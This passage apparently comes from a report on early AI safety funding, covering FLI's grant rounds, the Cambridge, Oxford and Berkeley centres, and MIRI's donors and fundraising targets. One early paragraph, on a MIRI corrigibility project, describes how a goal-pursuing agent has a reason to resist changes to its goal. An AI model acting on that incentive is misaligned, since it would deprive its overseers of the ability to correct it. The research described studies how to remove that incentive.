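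Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, asked what to do when a person cannot supervise every decision an AI system makes. He proposed a system guided by what its human operator would have done if involved. Such a system could be dangerous if it predicted the operator wrongly, and it would also need a way to handle questions too complicated for the operator to judge alone. His grant was only $50,000, though Open Philanthropy named his project among the approaches to learning human values that it was pleased to see.

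MIRI's main award was $250,000 for a project led by Benja Fallenstein in the agent foundations programme. Part of the project concerned corrigibility, meaning an agent's willingness to let people correct it. An agent that pursues a goal normally has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because the changed agent would no longer pursue it. Fallenstein's team planned to build simplified mathematical models of agents without that incentive. FLI also gave $196,650 to Bas Steunebrink at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA. In his summary, he complained that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines relied on such unrealistic assumptions that they did not prove much at all. He proposed instead to test how a machine behaves as it gains experience.

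Dietterich, who was president of the main professional association for AI researchers, received $200,000 for work closer to ordinary machine learning. AI systems can handle uncertainty that their designers anticipated, such as the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, but they do much worse in situations nobody thought of. He planned algorithms that would detect such situations, act cautiously and ask a person for help. Such a system would rule out unsafe actions before looking for the best of the rest.

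Heather Roff, at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study how people could keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons. Michael Webb, at Stanford, received $76,318 for research on the economic transition to AI. Neither subject has much to do with extinction, so the competition total overstates how much FLI gave to AI safety as people in the field used the term. The estimate that FLI's grants paid for two-fifths of the field's spending in 2016 may be too high for the same reason.

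### How large the grants were

The average project grant was about $149,000 and the median about $130,000. Ten of the 32 grants were for less than $100,000, which was supposed to be roughly the minimum, and none was close to $500,000. Seven were for exactly $200,000, apparently because the panel cut larger requests to a round number, as the rules allowed.

FLI was right to say in its email that large projects had little chance. The rejected proposals remain confidential, so it is impossible to tell whether very small projects really did better than medium-sized ones.

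Most of the grants did not pay for much research. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310, together with a smaller grant from FHI, would support a part-time researcher for about a year. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. The academics may have had other funding, or may have charged only part of someone's salary to the grant. Either would make it harder to credit FLI with everything a project produced.

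### Which total is right

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published at least four different totals for the programme. The largest is in the heading of its announcement of the winners, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. That figure combines Musk's $10 million pledge with Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million, so it includes about $4 million that FLI was holding back for later. The text of the announcement gives "about $7 million" for the 37 awards.

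The 2015 annual report gives a figure of $7.1 million, close to the $7.19 million available for the first round from Musk ($6 million) and Open Philanthropy. But the individual awards in the report total $6.70 million, nearly half a million less than was available. FLI has not explained the difference. Some of Musk's money may have gone unallocated because of the yearly limit, or FLI may have used it to run the competition.

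The lowest total, $6.5 million, comes from a later archive page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. This may be the amount FLI eventually paid, because FLI could reduce or end grants at each yearly renewal. For comparisons with other commitments, $6.70 million is the best figure, because anyone can check it against the list of awards.

FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, of which 89% (about $2.6 million) went on research grants, mostly as first instalments. The recipients need not have used any of it that year, and Farquhar assumed that they did not. But the grants started on 1 September, so recipients had probably used some of the money by Christmas.

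### What Open Philanthropy disliked

Open Philanthropy was very pleased with the proposals and the panel's choices overall, and it called its complaints minor. The complaints are unusually specific for a funder writing about a grant it had just made. FLI's staff reviewed the page before publication, which makes factual errors in the complaints less likely but may have softened the criticism.

The most serious concern was about candour. FLI wanted Open Philanthropy's help in choosing among the proposals, which required being open about their weaknesses, but it also wanted money, which gave it a reason to make them sound good. Between the two rounds, FLI asked how much Open Philanthropy might give and supplied an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of the reviewers. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones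 than the estimate had implied. FLI let them see every proposal and every written report from the panel, so this was hardly concealment, but a funder that relied on the estimate would have thought too highly of the field.

The other complaints were mostly about haste. Some applicants did not know which subjects were eligible, or whether they should negotiate the 15% cap with their universities. Others worried about who was on the panel. The pressure on budgets caused the most trouble. Applicants had to write up to 15 pages for a grant that might pay for less than one student, and several told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds.

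Open Philanthropy suspected that this helped to explain why so few of the winning projects involved deep learning. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was already one of the most active areas of AI research and is now the basis of nearly all the leading AI systems. Only one of the 37 projects refers to it directly in its title, a $121,642 project by Fuxin Li at the Georgia Institute of Technology on predicting when a deep network will be wrong. Other projects may well have used deep networks without mentioning them in the title.

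The small budgets are at most part of the explanation, and Open Philanthropy did not claim otherwise. It never got to ask the applicants who withdrew why they had done so. FLI's rules probably contributed too. The institute told researchers not to propose anything that companies or government agencies would normally support, which in 2015 must have ruled out much work on deep learning. Few deep learning specialists had shown much interest in AI safety anyway. A competition with larger grants and a longer timetable might have attracted a few more of them, but probably not many.

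Open Philanthropy also faulted itself for not telling FLI that it expected more time to check the press release, which caused a fairly serious misunderstanding just before the announcement. For future competitions, it resolved to have researchers from the field read messages to applicants before they went out.

### The 2018 round and the remaining money

When FLI announced the winners in 2015, it planned to spend Musk's remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. It did not issue another call until December 2017. FLI argued that other funders and research groups had by then taken up AI safety, but were mostly working on short-term problems with existing systems. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) therefore limited the new round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform people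 at all cognitive tasks, or can learn to. Applicants had to show that their work dealt with AGI directly or was a necessary step towards making it safe, which projects like Roff's and Webb's would have struggled to do.

The review again had two stages, and the cap on overheads stayed at 15%. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 181 teams asked for a total of $47 million, and 10 of them won a total of $2 million. About one applicant in 18 succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015, but the average grant was larger, at $200,000. The two largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme at Yale on the governance of AI and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University, for mathematical research on controlling a very general AI.

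Two people won grants in both rounds. In the second, Evans received $225,000 for research on extending human reasoning to help make advanced AI safe, and Stefano Ermon at Stanford received $100,000 for a project on aligning AI systems with human values. Ermon's first grant had been for more reliable calculations with probabilities. It may have drawn him further into AI safety, as field-building is meant to do, or the second call may just have been narrower, and he wrote a proposal to fit it.

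The $2 million in grants that FLI announced in 2018 came from Musk's original $10 million, as did the first round, according to Conn (2018). The announcement's title, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, could suggest a new gift, but adding the $2 million to Musk's pledge would count the same money twice.

The two rounds account for at most $8 million of the pledge, since Musk's share of the first was no more than $6 million. FLI's lists of awards do not show what happened to the other $2 million or so, or whether Musk ever paid it. If the money was already available in 2015, and Musk and FLI had been willing to raise the $6 million limit, it would have more than covered the eight extra projects that Open Philanthropy paid for that year.

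## Grants to university centres in Cambridge, Oxford and Berkeley

Most winners of FLI's competition received enough to pay for part of one researcher's time. A research centre has to pay several people, and for long enough that they will move city and turn down other jobs. In 2015 and 2016, five centres at Cambridge, Oxford and Berkeley won grants large enough to do this, the longest lasting ten years. Two of the funders, FLI and Open Philanthropy, supported AI safety for its own sake. The others, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council (ERC), fund research on many subjects. Their money made the field slightly less dependent on rich individuals from the software industry, but much of it went to people whom those individuals already supported, and a good part was for subjects other than AI.

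### Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn. They announced it in November 2012, before it had an office or any long-term funding. A seed donation from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops and part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at FHI and now managed CSER as well. Stephen Hawking and other famous scientists joined the advisory board, but the centre had hardly any research staff for almost three years.

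CSER's first big application went to the ERC in January 2013. Price, Rees, Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta asked for five years of funding for "A New Science of Existential Risk". The proposal got through two rounds of review, and CSER expected to hire a full team in the spring of 2014 if it succeeded at the end of 2013. It appears to have failed at the last stage, because CSER still had only one researcher in September 2015.

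Cambridge received $2,744,668, or about $915,000 a year, for a project under Price that ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. The project was about how to study and manage the risks that powerful new technologies pose to humanity. Price's team planned to start with a rough model of what such management would need, try out parts of it and revise it as they learned. They also wanted many more scholars, technologists and policymakers to know about the problem.

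The foundation does not give a figure for AI, which it mentions, with biotechnology, as an example of a technology that might be dangerous. In October 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) advertised four posts, all of which the Templeton grant paid for. One researcher would work on how to evaluate extreme risks, including whether cost-benefit analysis can cope with tiny chances of enormous losses. Another would ask whether the culture of science is badly suited to managing such risks, and a third would study how to make inventors more careful without discouraging invention. The fourth post was for a project manager. AI came up only in a list of technical backgrounds that might be useful for the job on invention.

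It would be a mistake to count the whole Templeton grant as money for AI safety. In the summer of 2016 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2016) listed ten current research priorities, two of which were about AI. If the grant had been split equally among the ten, AI would have received a fifth of it, or about $550,000 over three years. Even this estimate could be too high, since the centre may have used other grants for its AI work.

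Before advertising the Templeton posts, CSER had run a more open recruitment round in which candidates proposed their own projects. It hired three people. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, arrived from Google in September 2015. Yang Liu came from Columbia University to work on decision theory for advanced AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped he would connect MIRI's research with academic philosophers. Bonnie Wintle, who joined in 2016, studied ways of spotting catastrophic risks early. By August 2016 CSER had eight researchers, whose subjects included biotechnology, disaster law and the ethics of population size. Of the seven newcomers it named, only Liu had AI as his listed subject.

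This was partly because CSER had moved much of its AI work into a separate centre funded by the Leverhulme Trust. CSER still planned to do more AI work itself. Four of its six additional priorities for the following year concerned AI, including technical safety research and the control of autonomous weapons.

All of CSER's funding was due to end in September 2018, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote two years earlier that finding money to continue after that date mattered more than growing further. The centre continued, and appears to be still open in 2026. In 2021 its website carried *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks that Sandberg includes among FHI's policy work.

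### The Strategic AI Research Centre

The largest award in FLI's 2015 competition was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Both universities announced the same grant in pounds, as £1 million. FLI listed the centre as the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) omitted "Policy" from the name, and the researchers eventually settled on Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre.

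The applicants said in their proposal summary, which is on the Future of Life Institute's website, that they would develop policies for governments and companies to adopt before AI exceeded human ability in most fields. They argued that policy on nuclear fission had followed the technology, and that the delay had created catastrophic risks. A strategy for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, they said, so work on it had to begin early. The nuclear example is a reasonable argument for an early start, but a weaker one for this centre, because it gives no reason to think that governments would listen to a small academic group.

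According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. This was probably true, but very few other institutes were working on the subject. FHI was then recruiting computer scientists, machine-learning researchers and policy analysts.

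Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the centre together (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, 2015), but neither university announced how they had divided the money. Most of the visible work took place in Oxford. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists about a dozen people who worked on the centre's papers and projects, nearly all of them at FHI, along with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. The only Cambridge project on the list is the preparation of the Leverhulme centre. The list does not show who was paid from the grant. Several people on it, such as Ord, Armstrong and Sandberg, had worked at FHI for years, and the grant may have covered only some of their time.

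The missing split also makes FHI's total uncertain. Sandberg's figure of $1.8 million for FHI researchers in FLI's first round must include the entire $1.5 million joint award. The Oxford Martin School names only two other FHI winners, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, and Evans's $227,212 accounts for most of the remaining $300,000. If Cambridge received half of the joint award, FHI's researchers got closer to $1.05 million.

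There was no formal announcement that the centre had ended. FLI's first grants ran for up to three years from September 2015, so the money was probably due to last until the summer of 2018, at an average of $500,000 a year. By then the work was continuing under a new name, the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which Dafoe had moved to FHI in 2017 to set up. Kumar calls GovAI the main research programme to have grown out of the centre. Kumar's page is dated 2016, but much of the text must be from 2018 or later. Three years after FLI had funded the centre to develop policy recommendations, Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, said on the page that the team did not yet have any robust enough to offer governments.

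GovAI became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape what Sandberg calls bureaucratic restrictions, and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre that FLI funded no longer exists under its own name, but GovAI is its successor.

### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a new centre on the future of AI. Price was to be its director and Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning professor, his deputy (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*). Its partners were Oxford, through Bostrom; Imperial College London, through the computer scientist Murray Shanahan; and Berkeley, through Stuart Russell. CSER staff had written the proposal, but the new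 centre was separate from CSER.

The grant is the best counterexample to Sandberg's view that academic funders avoid subjects without a track record. Leverhulme had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", and it committed funding for twice as long as Open Philanthropy later did at Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the length of the grant might matter most, because talented researchers would see that they could have a lasting career in the field. However, the grant added few new recipients. Price already ran CSER, Bostrom ran FHI and held FLI's largest grant, and Russell had FLI's largest project grant.

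The centre's broad remit may have helped to win over the trust. Ó hÉigeartaigh told FLI's readers that long-term AI safety would be the core of the centre's work, but that it would cover more than CSER's research on catastrophe and superintelligence. It would also study nearer problems, such as autonomous weapons, and questions not mainly about risk, such as how different kinds of intelligence compare. Cambridge's press release gave equal weight to the short term and the long term. Combining them meant that a philosopher studying how an autonomous weapon should be held to account could work in the same building as someone studying superintelligence, and that Cambridge could show results without waiting decades for disagreements about superintelligence to be settled.

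Outsiders can't tell how much of the £10 million went on preventing catastrophe. The first planned posts, five research jobs at Cambridge, suggest that a substantial share did. They were to cover technical AI safety, forecasts of AI's progress, policy and responsible innovation, and philosophy. The centre seems to have broadened later. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an undated page for potential donors, lists history, literary studies, media studies and design among its disciplines, alongside machine learning.

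Price recalled in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that the centre opened in October 2016. If its ten years of original funding began then, the money runs out this month, or in spring 2027 if the period began when the first researchers were due to start. Ó hÉigeartaigh said from the outset that the centre would seek further funding. The centre was active this year. A copy of its home page, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, lists a June 2026 workshop on AI that obeys the law. The donor page no longer includes Oxford among the partners, perhaps because Bostrom's institute has closed.

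### FHI's grants from the ERC and Open Philanthropy

Bostrom won €2 million from the ERC in August 2015 for a project on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should avoid a possibly disastrous activity until scientists understand the danger. According to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), Bostrom objected that the research needed to understand a danger can itself be dangerous. For example, an experiment to test whether people can safely cool the climate might damage it. He also thought that many such decisions depend more on ethical questions, such as what people owe to future generations, than on remaining gaps in the science.

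The team planned to test its alternative on three cases: geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), biotechnology that could also be used for weapons, and automation and machine intelligence. AI was therefore about a third of the applied work and a smaller part of the whole project. The researchers later replaced geoengineering with information hazards (the dangers of spreading true information), according to *Periodic Reporting for period 4* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. That reporting period ended in March 2021, five and a half years after the award.

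Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder. In March 2017 it gave FHI £1,620,452 in general support, at a time when FHI's income and spending were each about £1 million a year. FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant into its reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) explains that FHI needed larger reserves because it relied mainly on academic grants, which arrived irregularly. With only £327,000 in reserve, FHI sometimes had to make job offers conditional on winning a grant. Reserves of £1.3 million would allow it to guarantee researchers' salaries between grants.

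Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date and hoped the money would help Bostrom write more. His argument against giving more was that doubling FHI's budget might add far less than double the value, because much of its most valuable work came from Bostrom, whose salary was already covered and who gave junior researchers little guidance. Beckstead also thought the institute was somewhat short of expertise in machine learning, though he expected recent hires to help.

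A year later Open Philanthropy offered FHI about eight times as much. *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) describes a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. The largest parts were for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt, for biosecurity and for GovAI. None of these depended on Bostrom's personal output, so the most serious part of Beckstead's objection did not apply. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's funding as "generous and unrestricted", which fits the 2017 grant much better than the 2018 one, because the 2018 grant was for named programmes.

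The larger sum was also a maximum. Open Philanthropy committed $12,250,810 and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. At about $1.30 to the pound, the maximum was worth roughly $17.5 million, so about 30% of it was still not firmly committed at the last revision in January 2021. Sandberg says that a large part of the grant remained unspent, but FHI may never have been given some of that money.

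Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling $20.4 million. Only one, the general support grant of $2.0 million, appears under its heading for AI risk. That heading therefore covers about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave FHI and omits the funding for GovAI in the 2018 package. The full total, however, also includes funding for biosecurity and the salaries of scholars in quite different fields.

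FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, stopped it from raising money or hiring. Over the next few years FHI lost lead researchers and many junior ones, and in late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, published by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, attributed the closure to the Faculty's decisions, but it relied on FHI's own statement and on Sandberg, and neither gives the Faculty's side. Sandberg accepts some of the blame because he thinks FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would react to what it said.

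### Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Russell. It was the funder's largest grant on AI risk up to then. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, put Open Philanthropy's total giving in the field at around $7.5 million. The CHAI grant made up about three-quarters of that total.

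Seven other professors joined Russell at the start, three from Berkeley and four from Cornell and Michigan. One of the main topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. The centre hoped to use text and video as well as direct observation. Another problem was how to give a machine an objective that involves concepts such as "health" or "death", which nobody has defined completely and which the machine can only partly observe. The centre might also study how to allow for people's inconsistency, as Evans was doing at Oxford.

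Open Philanthropy (2016) gave several reasons for the grant, mostly about field-building. A centre would make it easier for students and academics to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and would let researchers already working on it spend more time on it. A well-funded group at a leading university would also help establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning. Finally, Open Philanthropy's research on the history of philanthropy suggested that donors who successfully built new fields had very often funded new academic centres. This is weak evidence that centres work unless donors who failed to build fields were less likely to fund them.

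The remaining reason was Russell himself, who had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior academic who cared as much about the risks that most concerned it. FHI and MIRI had nobody with his standing among computer scientists.

Open Philanthropy also argued fairly carefully that the centre would not have started without its grant. Russell had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American military's research agency and $1.5 million from Leverhulme over ten years, but most of this money already had a use or soon would. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. The main reason for doubt is that he had also requested $7–10 million over ten years from the National Science Foundation, or $0.7–1 million a year, not much less than Open Philanthropy's $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the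 result because it was months away and the competition was hard to win. Its grant probably helped the centre start sooner and may well have been essential, but National Science Foundation funding could have produced something similar a year or so later.

Russell's Leverhulme funding is a tenth of the £10 million award, and his FLI grant is one of the 37 made in 2015. Adding CHAI's total income to the full Leverhulme and FLI awards would therefore count about $1.8 million twice.

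The grant was modest compared with Russell's plans. He thought that with full funding the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy saw a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Its grant and Leverhulme's together averaged about $1.26 million a year, so to spend $2 million CHAI would need other donors or have to use the grants more quickly.

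More money came, mainly from the same donor. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a much larger renewal in January 2021, of $11,955,246 over five years. This more than doubled the yearly average, to about $2.4 million. Open Philanthropy revised the sum in April 2024, so the centre must still have been using it then. The renewal was the donor's second five-year commitment to CHAI, and it nominally ended in January 2026. CHAI is probably still running, either on what remains of this grant or on newer ones.

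### Awards and spending

The table gives the average amount per year, as if the centre had spent its money evenly. Dollar values for grants in other currencies are approximate.

| Centre | Funder | Award | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2.74 million | October 2015 to September 2018 | $0.91 million |
| Strategic AI Research Centre | FLI | $1.5 million | 3 years from September 2015 (assumed) | $0.5 million |
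| Leverhulme centre | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million ($15 million) | 10 years | £1 million ($1.5 million) |
| FHI | ERC | €2 million ($2.2 million) | 5 years (assumed) | €0.4 million ($0.45 million) |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | £1.62 million ($2.0 million) | No fixed period | – |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Up to £13.4 million ($17.5 million) | 3 years | Up to £4.5 million ($5.8 million) |
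| CHAI | Open Philanthropy, 2016 | $5.56 million | 5 years | $1.11 million |
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $11.96 million | 5 years | $2.39 million |

The five awards from 2015 and 2016 total about $4.5 million a year, or about $3.4 million for AI if it accounted for a fifth of the Templeton grant and a third of the ERC grant. For 2017, Farquhar forecast $3.62 million for university technical research and AI strategy combined. If the centres had spent $3.4 million of that, almost nothing would have been left for other university and strategy groups. The most likely explanation is that the centres were spending well below these averages. Farquhar expected this because they would have to find staff first.

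Hiring was slow even when nothing went wrong. The Leverhulme grant became public in December 2015, and the first researchers were due to start 16 months later, in April 2017. CSER moved faster with its three-year Templeton grant, which began in October 2015. Applications for the four posts closed in November, and the successful candidates could start from January. Even so, CSER described its project on the culture of science as newly begun in the summer of 2016, more than a quarter of the way through the grant. A postdoctoral researcher who arrives that late can expect a contract of about two years, and a good candidate may prefer a longer one elsewhere.

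The centres sometimes had no suitable candidate for a post. In December 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CSER would hire a researcher on AI policy in the spring. By the summer this had become a post that CSER might fill if it found the right person. Few people at the time knew both AI and public policy well, and FHI was also looking for policy analysts.

Donors' rules caused other delays. Most grants to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) did not allow it to hire administrators, fundraisers or communications staff. In autumn 2015 CSER called the lack of a project manager its biggest bottleneck, and it was still short of such staff the following summer, when it had eight researchers to support. Without these staff, researchers spend their time on budgets and room bookings, although a donor who pays only for researchers may think that more of the money is going on research.

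Oxford was the extreme case. According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, which was awkward for an institute trying to study AI and biology. FHI's administrators jokingly invented a unit of effort, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. They had needed that many to get one small grant into an account FHI could use, after both the donor and the university had approved it. The administrators had a grievance and may have exaggerated, but the hiring freeze that followed did far more damage.

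Some of the money reached the university centres through outside organisations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit outside the university, hired machine-learning researchers to work with CHAI, and Open Philanthropy gave it $705,000 over two years for this and other help to the centre. Open Philanthropy also sent $400,000 for FHI's administration through a separate charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. An outside employer can hire quickly and pay for whatever staff a centre needs, but it can't award doctorates or appoint professors. It also lacks the standing of a university, which was a large part of what Open Philanthropy had hoped to gain at Berkeley.

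Open Philanthropy continued to fund FHI at Oxford after the hiring freeze began. Its list of grants includes $3.1 million in 2021 for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers, paid through the university over two years. FHI closed about three years after the grant.

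## Private donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other nonprofits

MIRI was not backed by a university, so it depended almost entirely on private donations. Between 2013 and 2017 donors gave it about $12.3 million, and it spent about $7.2 million. Most of the difference came from 2017, when a boom in cryptocurrency prices brought in donations much faster than MIRI could hire researchers.

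### Income, spending and staff

The sums in this table come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the institute's US tax filings. The staff numbers are approximate year-end counts from MIRI's reviews and fundraising posts.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1.33 million | $0.70 million | $1.78 million | 1 |
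| 2014 | $1.24 million | $0.95 million | $2.19 million | 3 |
| 2015 | $1.58 million | $1.65 million | $2.26 million | 6 |
| 2016 | $2.28 million | $1.76 million | $3.10 million | 7 |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | $2.12 million | $7.65 million | about 10 |

The last staff figure is an inference. MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten researchers and engineers over two years and expected this to roughly double its research staff, so it presumably already had about ten.

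From 2014 on, the totals in MIRI's reviews agree with the filings to within $8,000. The 2013 totals differ because MIRI then counted its year from March to February to include late gifts to its winter fundraisers. By that count, it raised about $1.57 million, excluding gifts in kind.

MIRI grew fastest in 2015. Its research staff doubled and its spending rose by 74%, while contributions rose by only 28%. That was the only one of the five years in which MIRI spent more than its donors gave.

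### The largest donors

Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, made the biggest gift of 2013. He gave $525,000 in XRP, Ripple's currency, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). By the following March, MIRI had sold about a quarter of the coins for $227,000. At that price, the whole gift would have been worth about $900,000. McCaleb gave roughly another $105,000 in 2014. In a post in the Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI Matters and Other MIRI News*, he wrote that researchers largely agreed AI would probably surpass people at most cognitive tasks this century.

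Peter Thiel gave MIRI $250,000 in the year to February 2014. His foundation gave about the same amount in calendar 2014, including $100,000 to match other people's donations, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). The two periods overlap by two months, so the total may be less than $500,000. Thiel stopped giving in 2015, according to Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016).

MIRI's income grew even though it had lost a donor who supplied a fifth of its 2014 contributions. An anonymous donor gave $219,000, FLI's grants brought in $167,000, and at least $137,000 came through Raising for Effective Giving (which raises money from professional poker players) and a related foundation. But the $219,000, which partly made up for the loss of a regular donor, was a one-off gift and might not be repeated.

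Jaan Tallinn's documented gifts in these years were modest for one of the field's two key early funders. He gave $100,000 in the year to February 2014, and in summer 2014 he, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall together provided $200,000 in matching funds. More of his money reached MIRI indirectly from 2017.

Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist who co-founded the biotechnology company Recursion Pharmaceuticals, gave MIRI $300,000 in 2016. He later helped it recruit and is listed as a director from its 2018 filing onwards. Evans was already the chairman, so two of the larger donors had a formal say in how MIRI was run, in addition to any influence their donations gave them.

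In 2017 cryptocurrency made up about 42% of contributions, or roughly $2.5 million, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). These were the largest gifts:

| Donor | Currency | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Ether | $1.01 million |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | Ether | $764,970 |
| Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, poker players | Bitcoin | $295,899 |

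These donations total $2.44 million, nearly all of the cryptocurrency money. Half a dozen people gave most of it, although MIRI thanked "the cryptocurrency community".

Open Philanthropy, which by then aimed to support about half of MIRI's budget, paid another $1.25 million. That money and the two large gifts of ether totalled just over $3 million, which was more than half of what MIRI raised that year and well above what it spent. Without any cryptocurrency, MIRI would still have raised about $3.4 million, about 50% more than in 2016.

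### How much came from small donors

MIRI did not publish a total for small donations, but subtracting the large gifts it identified gives an upper limit. The first row covers March 2013 to February 2014, and the others cover calendar years.

| Year | Identified large gifts and grants | Everyone else | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $0.88 million | $0.69 million | 44% |
| 2014 | $0.62 million | $0.62 million | 50% |
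| 2015 | $0.52 million | $1.06 million | 67% |
| 2016 | $0.98 million | $1.31 million | 57% |
| 2017 | $3.89 million | $1.96 million | 34% |

The other donors gave nearly three times as much in 2017 as in 2013. Their share fell after 2015 only because the biggest gifts grew faster.

Many of these people gave substantial amounts, though. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) breaks down the $2,504,625 that 358 donors gave to its December 2017 fundraiser. Forty-two people who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 contributed $631,595, or about $15,000 each. Another 75 who gave between $500 and $5,000 contributed $113,556. At most 241 people can have given less than $500, so together they gave no more than about $120,000. Gifts below $5,000 therefore made up less than a tenth of the total.

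If the rest of the year followed the same pattern, such gifts made up at most about $0.5 million of the $5.85 million MIRI raised. The figure could be a little higher, because people who give small sums monthly would show up less in a December appeal.

The number of donors is a poor guide to income. MIRI had slightly more donors in 2014 than in 2017, when it had 745, but raised about a fifth as much money. Many of the 2014 donors came through SV Gives, a one-day appeal in Silicon Valley that brought in about $175,000, including about $63,000 in prizes and matching money from sponsors.

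Most donors seem to have come from the same online circles. MIRI asked people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first heard of it. Of about 35 who replied, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's essays and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI concluded that it was very hard to win donors who had not already spent a long time around effective altruism or discussions of AI risk. According to its *2016 in review* (2017), MIRI kept 89% of its 2015 donors' money in 2016, compared with an average of 46% across American charities. But 45% of individual donors came back, about the normal rate, so the loyal donors were mostly people who gave a lot.

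### How the fundraising targets worked

Until 2014 MIRI relied on matching challenges, in which a few rich donors promised to match what others gave, up to a limit. In the summer of 2015 it dropped the matching and published several fundraising targets, explaining what it would do at each level. It raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than in any of its earlier drives (Soares, 2015, *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*). Nate Soares, who had become executive director that year, used the money to speed up hiring.

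The targets came from a calculation about runway, meaning how long an organisation could keep going on its reserves. For 2017 it went roughly like this:

1. MIRI estimated that with the hiring it wanted, it would spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019.
2. It wanted to enter 2019 with a runway of a year and a half. Its reserves and the next payment from Open Philanthropy would give it only about nine months.
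3. The missing nine months would cost about $2.6 million at the 2019 rate of spending.
4. MIRI assumed that a third of its donations before 2019 would arrive during the current fundraiser. A third of $2.6 million is about $875,000.

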